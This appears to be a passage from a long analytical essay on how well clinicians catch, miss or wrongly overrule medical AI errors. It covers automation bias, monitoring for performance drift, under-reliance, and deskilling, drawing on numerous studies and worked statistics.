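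Part of the explanation is that the participants' choices limited what they could learn. Someone who treats 27 of 30 patients sees only three untreated ones, too few to judge well what would have happened without the drug. This explanation is weaker for the patients labeled less sensitive. In the second experiment, a typical participant treated 11 of them and left 19 untreated, and could have seen that the treated and untreated patients recovered equally often.

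These experiments do not measure how often people catch an AI's mistakes, because the AI never made a diagnosis that a participant could correct. It was reasonable for participants to follow the labels at first, since they had no other information about the patients, but they failed to change their minds as evidence accumulated. Real doctors may do better because they know more about their patients and diseases and usually have more than two options. However, real outcomes take weeks or years to appear, and doctors rarely see 60 of them in a row.

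Vinas and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment how reliable they thought the AI was and how they felt about AI in general. Neither answer predicted how strongly the labels influenced their treatment decisions. So a hospital could not have picked out the better reviewers by asking doctors whether they trusted the system.

### Why estimates run from 7% to most of the AI's errors

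Automation bias looks much rarer in some studies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) reports a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

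In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or 7% of the assisted estimates. That rate is within the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in other specialties, and Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that the rate is fairly stable.

However, the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. To assess oversight, we should count only the estimates where the AI was wrong. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images. If it was on the wrong side of the threshold for all ten of the others, the experts had 280 opportunities to be misled, and the 38 errors are 14% of those. But a poor estimate can still fall on the correct side. If the AI was on the wrong side for only two images, there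 were 56 opportunities, and the share rises to 68%. Leaving out experts who were already wrong without the AI would raise both figures. So we can't tell from the 38 errors whether the experts usually resisted the AI when it was wrong or usually followed it.

Some of the 38 switches may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' answers vary a lot on this task, and a pathologist who sees the same image two weeks later might cross the threshold even without the AI.

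The mammography results look much less extreme when expressed in the same way, as a share of all readings. Suppose Dratsch's radiologists would have been right in 80% of cases if the suggestions had not misled them. Wrong suggestions, which appeared in 30% of cases, then lowered the most experienced group's accuracy on those cases by 34.5 points. That amounts to additional errors in about 10% of all their readings, which is within the range from Goddard's review, even though this group missed more than half of the AI's errors. For the least experienced group, the figure is about 18%.

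A rate calculated over all cases also falls automatically as an AI improves. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, wrong advice can spoil at most 1% of decisions, even if the reviewer always follows it. A low rate is good for the average patient but is weak evidence of whether the reviewer is catching errors.

Even with the same denominator, the studies' results would differ, partly because they show the AI's answer at different times. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned some physicians to make a diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestion and others to see the suggestion first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestion first did worse. Because the order was random, this is good evidence that order matters. Participants in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* always saw the label first, which Vinas and colleagues consider the most common arrangement in practice.

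Clinicians are also less likely to catch the AI's errors on difficult tasks, because they are less likely to know the right answer and have more reason to lean on advice when they are unsure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for ultrasound specialists, cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. It also cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

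The evidence that time pressure has the same effect is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown per image for half of the task. The experts made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. In those switches, though, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. Across all the images, the experts also gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight under time pressure. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to rule out a moderate difference in how often experts made harmful switches, and a countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

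Finally, researchers often simulate the AI or plant its errors, as in the heart-sound experiment. The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main set of cases and in half of the residents' cases. Clinicians would probably catch a smaller share of errors from an AI that seldom made them. Planted errors may also be easier to correct than real ones, because a researcher can attach a wrong answer to a straightforward case.

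Other features of these experiments probably make clinicians look worse than they are. No real patient is at risk, the clinicians cannot order another test or ask a colleague, and they may assume that the researchers gave them a system that works. In practice, clinicians caught about three-quarters of the false electrocardiogram readings, which suggests that they can perform better outside the laboratory. But that result concerns one type of error, and a cardiac rhythm is easier to check than a faint shadow on a mammogram. Sánchez concludes that the studies of harm are too small or limited in design to establish how large the effect is. That is fair if the aim is a single estimate for all of medicine, but the evidence that wrong advice lowers accuracy is much stronger, because the effect appears in randomized experiments with different kinds of clinicians, tasks and AI.

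### Whether the bias is toward machines

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Shimizu have also objected to the trial by Qazi and colleagues on the grounds that wrong information from a human colleague misleads doctors too. The trial compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, so it shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that doctors defer to machines in particular. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, describes a method that "precisely quantifies automation bias". To do that, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same errors from a person.

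This is a sound criticism of the trial, and it applies to most of the other experiments here. An earlier experiment by Vinas and colleagues offers some support for it. They ran the same task with members of the public, without explicitly presenting the labels as AI-generated. Those participants also followed the false labels and misjudged the drug, so people can make this mistake without any special trust in machines.

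However, some indirect evidence suggests that people may give more weight to algorithms than to other people. Psychologists measure how far people move from their own estimate toward someone else's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 in general research on advice, compared with 0.54 for general practitioners who received cancer risk estimates from an AI. The pathologists averaged 0.51. But these figures come from different tasks and groups, and giving advice a weight of about half can be sensible if the adviser is as good as you are.

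When a hospital relies on a doctor to stop an AI's errors, it makes little difference to oversight whether the doctor would have followed the same bad advice from a colleague. If the doctor orders a needless biopsy because the AI recommended it, the patient is no better off if a colleague's recommendation would have had the same effect. In the formula, c is equally low in both cases, and the same number of errors reaches patients.

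The best remedy depends on the cause. If doctors trust machines too much, warnings about AI might help. If any confident answer sways them too easily, such warnings would miss much of the problem, and it might be better to withhold the AI's answer until doctors have reached their own.

If an AI and a human adviser mislead doctors equally when they are wrong, and the AI is wrong no more often, a hospital that replaces a colleague's second opinion with an AI's has not necessarily weakened its safeguards. Even then, colleagues make different mistakes from one another, whereas a widely used AI can give the same wrong answer to every doctor who sees a similar case.

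## Whether clinicians notice that an AI system is failing

A doctor who corrects an AI's mistake by checking it against the patient's scan or symptoms protects that patient, but the mistake may be a sign that the whole system has become unreliable. To notice this, someone has to compare the system's recent record with its earlier one over many patients. A doctor can judge single cases well without knowing that the AI's error rate has doubled. If doctors still catch the same share of errors, twice as many will reach patients.

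### How systems degrade

An AI system can get worse even if nobody alters it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes. The patients or images may no longer resemble the ones the developers used, a disease may become more or less common, or the same findings may come to mean something different, for instance after medical practice changes.

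New equipment can change how often an AI system flags patients. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past screenings in the UK. It flagged 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older Hologic machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

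The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to predict which of more than five million veterans will die or go into hospital within 90 days. Changes in patients and their care affected its performance. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found that, among the tenth of veterans with the highest risk scores, the share who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. In both years, however, this group included about 48% of all veterans who died or went into hospital. By that measure the algorithm ranked patients as well as before, and nearly all of the decline came from deaths and hospital stays becoming rarer during the pandemic.

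Faulty inputs, technical errors and cyberattacks can also make a system fail, and so can a software update, even one that improves average performance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial mammography AI on the same Norwegian screenings. The new version gave its highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the old version. But 11 of those cancers lost the highest score, as did 24 of the 200 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. A radiologist who had learned which cancers the old version tended to catch would have had to relearn this for the new one. A hospital may not know that a language model has changed, because local teams cannot reliably detect a vendor's silent version changes, according to *A Clinical Quality-Assurance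 Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare*.

Experts disagree about how often AI tools degrade. A joint statement by radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, tells users to expect it. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls it a risk, not a certainty, and cautions against relying on a much-quoted finding that 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets got worse over time. Those combinations came from several fields, so the figure does not estimate how many medical tools will degrade. If many systems stay reliable, clinicians who assume that a familiar one still works will often be right and so have little reason to keep checking.

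### Why one clinician sees too little

Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 5% to 10%. In a batch of 20 cases where the clinician later learns the right answer, the AI would make an average of one error before the rise and two after. Chance can easily hide that difference, because an AI with a 5% error rate makes two or more errors in 26% of such batches, and an AI with a 10% error rate makes at most one error in 39% of them.

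The number of checked cases needed, n, depends on the old error rate, p₀, and the new one, p₁:

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, n is about 150 checked cases if the clinician already knows the old rate. If they have to estimate it, they need about 340 checked cases from before the change and 340 from after it. A more accurate AI is harder to monitor, since a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 790 checked cases to detect even when the old rate is known.

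A clinician who learns the right answer in five cases a week would need 30 weeks to collect 150 such cases, and would have to keep a tally. Many learn it less often. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they often hear how a patient did only if the patient comes back. These patients are not a fair sample, because treatment has often failed them. Learning the right answer can also take years. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed.

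Clinicians could instead judge the AI by how often they disagree with it. This doesn't require knowing outcomes, but the clinicians' own errors make a change in the AI's error rate harder to detect. On a yes-or-no task, a clinician who is right 75% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI would disagree with it in 27.5% of cases if the AI's error rate were 5%, and in 30% if that rate doubled to 10%. Detecting so small a change would take about 2,000 cases.

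Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that clinicians are the first to notice recurring errors or shifts in an AI's behavior. This is plausible for recognizable errors. If an AI keeps mistaking heart monitor leads for disease, a radiologist can see the pattern after a few X-rays. A general rise in ordinary errors would probably be harder to notice because it has no such pattern.

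A very large failure should also be noticeable. If the AI started getting every case wrong, the clinician in the example would disagree with it in 75% of cases, up from about 25%.

### An experiment with a failing AI

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues tested a failure of that size. Its 48 participants, who ranged from final-year medical students to senior physicians, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from what they were told was a 96% accurate AI. In fact, the researchers had chosen the advice themselves. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with an image of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

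Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Participants rated their confidence in every answer, and their trust in the AI after every fifth recording.

From the first block to the last, the participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% to 58.3%. Half of them also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and those answers did not become significantly less accurate, so harder recordings probably don't explain the fall. Those participants did become less confident in their unaided answers. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so participants were still neutral about an AI that was always wrong. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had become less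 reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. That would have been reasonable at the start, because when a physician who is right 75% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, the AI is right in 89% of cases. But this physician should disagree with such an AI on only two or three recordings in ten. In the last block, the same physician would typically have disagreed on seven or eight. If the AI were still 96% accurate, seven or more disagreements in ten would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The participants who answered first could see every disagreement, yet only a third of them reported a decline when asked.

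Participants relied on the AI too little at first and too much as it got worse. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, because they accepted too much bad advice. To do well throughout, they would have had to defer to the AI at the start and reject more of its advice later, which is difficult for someone who has not noticed it getting worse.

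The AI's advice was always wrong in the last block, so participants' accuracy there equals their catch rate. They caught 58.3% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first caught 52.1% of the errors, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. The effect of the AI's decline differed significantly between the two groups, but with 24 people in each, the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. So the experiment is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and it showed no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted. Xu and colleagues did find a benefit among physicians diagnosing skin conditions.

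Eighteen participants were students and only 11 were experienced physicians. Experience made no detectable difference, but 11 people are too few to show whether it protects against this kind of failure. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline. The mismatched images in the last block may also have confused participants, and Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the wrong advice.

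The AI also failed in abrupt steps within a single sitting. A real system would probably decline more slowly, which is harder to notice, but clinicians would have weeks to become suspicious and could discuss their suspicions with colleagues. The experiment is therefore better evidence that clinicians can miss a drastic failure than of how often they would miss a typical one.

### Monitoring across many cases

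Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share the job, because they can follow a system across many patients without also having to treat them. Pooling cases solves much of the problem of each clinician having too few. Thirty clinicians who each learn five right answers a week would together collect 150. But someone still has to establish those answers, which takes time, so monitors also look for warnings in data that arrive sooner.

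An AI system's inputs can give early signs that it may be failing. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization. Missing or late input data gave early warning of trouble, while documentation delays held up data on patients' outcomes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a clinic that took 100 CT images a day, where the share of images unlike those the AI was built for rose from under 1% to between 3% and 5%. One monitoring method raised an alarm within two days.

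The AI's outputs can also reveal a problem. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at 12 London screening sites, with no effect on patients' care. After about two weeks, they saw that it would have recalled 11% to 12% of women for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 4% to 5%. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016, which were out of date by 2023. They could correct the threshold without waiting for cancer diagnoses. Still, recall rates varied so much from week to week that a gradual drift would have been hard to see. For this problem, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a measure over time and trigger an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The hospital then has to find the cause.

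An algorithm's output rates can stay the same while its errors increase. The risk algorithm always placed a tenth of veterans in the top tenth, so tracking how many it placed there would have shown no change. Ravi Parikh, the study's senior author, explains in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that one of the agency's quality measures, the share of high-risk veterans who received palliative care, also appeared stable. Yet among the high-risk veterans who received that care, the share of false alarms rose from 61% to 69%.

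Hospitals could also monitor how often clinicians agree with the AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with past chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the monitoring platform. At one trust, the four readers' agreement with the AI rose from about 70% to just over 80% over ten sessions. Without knowing the right answers, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had learned to trust a good system or had stopped checking it. If clinicians defer to the AI, their agreement will stay high even when the AI fails, so this measure works worst where automation bias is strongest.

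Monitors therefore still need some cases with reliable answers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that an AI has reported as normal on its own. Incident reports from staff are unlikely to be enough, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. The sample also has to be large enough to examine groups of patients separately, since a good average can hide a decline in one group.

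Few hospitals seem to monitor AI tools systematically. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, most of whom could describe an AI model that had failed. In nearly all of these cases, people had discovered the failure by chance or through an improvised check. One interviewee recalled a non-AI hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

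Routine checks can find AI failures that clinicians miss, though sometimes late. At Penn Medicine, an algorithm that predicts which patients are likely to die became 7 percentage points less accurate during the pandemic. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, a routine technical check revealed the decline, but by then the algorithm had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to have conversations that might have spared patients unnecessary chemotherapy.

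## When clinicians overrule an AI that is right

The physicians in the heart-sound experiment relied on the AI too little before it began to fail. Cabitza and colleagues argue that under-reliance is more common in medicine than automation bias and leads to more wrong diagnoses.

If they are right, rubber-stamping becomes a weaker argument against human review, because reviewers are clinging to their own answers. But clinging to wrong answers raises the wrong-override rate, w, which strengthens another argument against review.

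### Six experiments in which clinicians mostly held firm

Between 2021 and 2025, Cabitza and colleagues tested more than 300 medical professionals on six diagnostic tasks. Twelve radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, seven orthopedic specialists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 21 clinicians read electrocardiograms. Another 274 assessed endoscopy videos for bleeding, small-bowel inflammation or the severity of ulcerative colitis. Each recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The AI was right in about 80% of cases in the five tasks for which its accuracy was reported.

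Cabitza and colleagues describe each case with three digits, for the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the clinician's final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In a 101 case, the clinician kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. In a 100 case, the clinician gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The pattern for under-reliance is 010, where the clinician kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. If the clinician accepted the AI's correction, the case is 011.

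When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians switched to its answer in 28% of cases. Cabitza and colleagues report the split between good and bad switches as log-odds. Their pooled figure for automation bias is −1.50, which means that clinicians who were right at first kept their answer about 4.5 times as often as they gave it up. The figure for the opposite tendency, which they call self-anchoring, is 0.70, which means that clinicians who were wrong at first kept their answer about twice as often as they gave it up.

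The text of the same paper gives different pooled figures, −1.83 and 0.56, which change the ratios to about 6.2 and 1.75. The paper also gives two figures for how much the AI improved accuracy, 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results. Every finding goes in the same direction in both versions, but the exact sizes are uncertain.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases shows what these ratios mean for patients. Without the AI's advice, the clinicians are right in 750 cases. The AI is right in 800, and the two disagree in 270.

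| Pattern | Clinician's first answer | AI | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | 640 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 53 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 107 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 90 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 20 |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 90 |

When clinicians review the AI's output, the final answer is right in 783 of 1,000 cases. That is 3.3 points better than the clinicians alone, close to the gain in the paper's results, but the AI alone would have been right in 800. The clinicians correct 45% of the AI's errors and wrongly change about 13% of its correct outputs. The ratio of these two rates, c/w, is about 3.4, and at this level of AI accuracy it must exceed 4 for review to improve on the AI alone.

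At least one of the two was right in 910 cases, but the final answer was wrong in 127 of them. The clinician gave up a right answer in only 20 of those 127 cases and kept a wrong one in the other 107. Part of the imbalance arises because a clinician who disagrees with a more accurate AI is more often the one who is wrong, and so has more chances to keep a wrong answer.

The average covers large differences between tasks. The knee radiologists switched in only 13% of disagreements and kept their errors about six times as often as they corrected them. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, which could be chance. The spine specialists switched in 44% of disagreements and corrected their errors nearly four times as often as they kept them, but still rarely gave up a right answer. Their accuracy rose by more than nine points, even though the AI was less accurate than they were on average.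 This is the selective reliance that advocates of human review hope for, but the evidence comes from seven people reading 12 images each. On electrocardiograms and the bleeding videos, the tendency to keep errors was too weak to distinguish from no tendency.

Cabitza and colleagues call automation bias negligible across all six tasks. That is too generous if the clinician's job is to stop the AI's errors. When the AI contradicts their right answers, clinicians keep 4.5 answers for every one they abandon, which means they abandon 18%. At 6.2 to one, they abandon 14%. Still, keeping 82% to 86% is much better than the 64% kept by the endoscopists who worked with a real AI tool.

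### Why "appropriate reliance" was only 28%

The paper's headline result is that clinicians relied on the AI appropriately in only 28% of cases. (They also switched in 28% of disagreements, but the match is a coincidence.) The low score is largely a product of how Cabitza and colleagues define appropriate reliance, so it does not show that clinicians mishandled nearly three-quarters of their cases.

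The score counts every case in which the clinician accepted a correction or resisted a wrong suggestion, as well as the rare cases in which the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first and the clinician ended up right. When both were right from the start, the case counts only if the clinician became more confident after seeing the AI's answer. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6, so a clinician who began at 6 could not become more confident, and a correct diagnosis that the AI confirmed would lower the score. When both were wrong throughout, the case counts if the clinician became less confident.

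In the invented set, 143 cases count toward the score automatically, 53 in which the clinicians accepted a correction and 90 in which they resisted a wrong suggestion. The score would reach 28% if confidence moved in the right direction in only 137 of the 730 cases where the clinician and the AI agreed. So clinicians could score 28%, which Cabitza and colleagues classify as poor, while giving the right final diagnosis in 78% of cases.

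Changes in confidence can matter, since a doctor who is surer of a correct diagnosis may start treatment sooner. But average confidence rose by only about three points on a 100-point scale, so most confirmed diagnoses probably received no credit. The ratios of kept to abandoned answers are better evidence of under-reliance because they don't depend on confidence.

### Whether the clinicians should have switched more

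Keeping one's own answer is a mistake only if the AI is more likely to be right. In two of the six tasks, spinal X-rays and ulcerative colitis, the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so clinicians had good reason to trust themselves. In the invented set, the AI is right in 59% of disagreements. Clinicians who always deferred to it would get 800 cases right instead of 783, but they would catch none of its errors.

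The clinicians also showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They switched in about a third of disagreements when the AI was right and in less than a fifth when it was wrong. If they had simply been stubborn, the two rates would have been equal.

The experiments may have encouraged clinicians to keep their own diagnoses, because everyone committed to one before seeing the AI's, and it is harder to abandon an answer after recording it. The radiologists who so often followed wrong suggestions on mammograms did not have to commit to an answer first. The two results are therefore compatible, since clinicians may rely on an AI's answer when they see it early and discount it when it arrives after their own. The experiments also had no group that reconsidered its diagnoses without AI, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from reconsidering.

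There is also a good argument that under-reliance is the safer fault. More deferential clinicians with the same skill, who go along with the AI in 80% of disagreements, would do slightly better than those in the invented set while the AI works, getting 79% of final answers right instead of 78%. But if the AI degraded until it was right only half the time, and its errors no longer overlapped with the clinicians' own, the deferential group would fall to 55%, while the clinicians in the invented set would still be right in 72% of cases. A hospital that worries about such failures might gladly give up one percentage point of accuracy for that protection.

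This argument depends on clinicians staying firm when the AI repeatedly contradicts them, and the heart-sound experiment gives reason to doubt that they do. Staying firm also does more harm as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the clinician, because more of the answers the clinician refuses to change are wrong.

### Pairs compared with the AI alone

Most studies of clinicians using AI compare them with clinicians working without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, and 76 of the 87 that made this comparison favored the clinicians with AI. But only 36 of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 cannot show whether the clinicians improved on the AI's performance. The review also cites a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve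 clinicians' performance but that a clinician and an AI together seldom outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 found the same shortfall in many fields. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the loss was concentrated in decision-making tasks, whereas human-AI pairs that created content tended to gain. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

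The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The pair usually did better than either alone when the person was better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Under-reliance helps to explain this, since people who keep their own answers about equally often in both situations will lose more when those answers are worse. The AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI. The dependence on relative skill is more likely to last, which is a problem when people review systems that outperform them.

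The best-known numbers on clinicians who work with language models are still very imprecise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies published up to June 2025 and found only ten that met their criteria. Two of them measured diagnostic accuracy. Together they suggest that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without. This estimate is almost uninformative, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both a drop in accuracy of more than 90% and a thirtyfold improvement.

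Two other studies scored the overall quality of diagnosis and management, and clinicians with a model gained 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). Wang and colleagues also calculated that the result of a new study would probably fall between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always outperform the model alone. That agrees with the larger literature, but ten studies can add little evidence to it.

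### When the AI is far ahead of its reviewer

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which an AI system, MAI-DxO, was far more accurate than the physicians it was compared with. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the evaluation, which used simulations of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each simulation begins with a few sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a second language model, which has the full case file, reveals only the findings they request.

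EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the benchmark's complex cases. Physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references and in 22% when they could not. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The gap was smaller in a study of real emergency patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes the study, which was conducted by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

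All these scores come from physicians and AI working separately, so they do not include a catch rate or a wrong-override rate. But they can show how much under-reliance would reduce accuracy. The last column of the table assumes that the physicians review the AI's diagnoses and respond to disagreement as in the invented set above, keeping 82% of their right answers when the AI is wrong and two-thirds of their wrong answers when it is right. It also assumes that their errors are independent of the AI's.

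| | AI alone | Physicians alone | Cases where only the AI is right, for each where only the physician is | Physicians reviewing the AI (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | 83% | 36% | 8.7 | 53% |
| Simulated emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 4.5 | 59% |
| Real emergency records | 67% | 55% | 1.7 | 62% |

In every row, the reviewed diagnoses are more accurate than the physicians' own but less accurate than the AI's. On the journal cases, the reviewers would catch 29% of the AI's errors but replace 43% of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. To match the AI's accuracy at that catch rate, they could replace no more than 6% of its correct diagnoses. They would have to keep only about one in eleven of their own wrong answers when the AI was right, instead of two in three.

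Real physicians would probably defer more once they learned how accurate the AI was, so the last column illustrates the danger of the habit and is not a forecast. But deference alone could raise the pair's accuracy only to the AI's 83%. To do better, the physicians would have to recognize the few disagreements in which they were right, when the AI was right in almost nine times as many.

Physicians might judge the AI's answers better than their own scores suggest, because finding a flaw in a diagnosis can be easier than working out the right one. A physician who doubts the AI's answer can also order another test instead of substituting their own diagnosis. The formula counts this only if it leads to the right answer, but in practice it may be one of the most useful things a reviewer does.

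The simulations also leave out situations where a reviewer's overrides would be more useful. Nori and colleagues note that none of the journal cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease the patient did not have. In an ordinary clinic, where many patients have nothing serious, these false alarms could make up a large share of the AI's errors, and a family doctor might be good at catching them.

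The physicians were generalists working alone on cases they would normally refer to specialists. The 2025 version had 21 of them, with a median of 12 years' experience, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. A specialist reviewing the AI within their own field would presumably have the right answer more often. Neither the physicians nor the AI had to examine a patient or judge whether a history was reliable, because the simulation supplied the findings in writing. When a case file lacked the result of a test they ordered, the language model made up a plausible one. A doctor at the bedside can notice when the AI has been given wrong information, but these simulations could not test that.

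Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This should show how much of the gap remains with real patients. To find out whether physician review improves the AI's answers, the researchers would also need to show some of the physicians the AI's assessments and record which answers they change.

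## Whether using AI erodes the skill that review depends on

The skill that lets a clinician recognize an AI's errors needs practice, and routine use of AI takes some of that practice away. According to *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, clinicians who delegate a task to a machine lose chances to repeat it, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they learn. Their work also shifts from doing the task to supervising it.

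Other professions have had this problem with older kinds of automation. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites research on airline pilots in automated cockpits, whose skills declined when they seldom practiced them. Cognitive skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures, declined most. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

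### How lost practice would lower the catch rate

In the earlier example, the reviewer's unaided accuracy on the AI's errors (h) was 70%, the holding rate (s) was 60% and the catch rate was 42%. If h falls by a fifth, to about 55%, and s stays the same, the catch rate falls to 33%. Out of every 100 errors the AI makes, 67 get through instead of 58. The AI would have to make about 13% fewer errors to compensate.

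Lost skill can also raise the wrong-override rate. Less skilled reviewers reach more wrong answers of their own, and if they keep those answers after seeing the AI's correct ones, as clinicians often did in the experiments by Cabitza and colleagues, they will override more of the AI's correct outputs.

The holding rate may also change, because people who are less sure of their skill may defer to the AI more often. A physicist interviewed for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) always checked the AI's work but sometimes felt self-doubt when disagreeing with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked 389 radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year of AI use, they rejected 30% of the AI's detections, and disagreement declined sharply after that. These figures don't show who was right, so the radiologists may have learned to trust a good system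 or stopped trusting themselves.

### Three studies of colonoscopy

The most direct evidence about clinicians comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected polyps on the screen during the search. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

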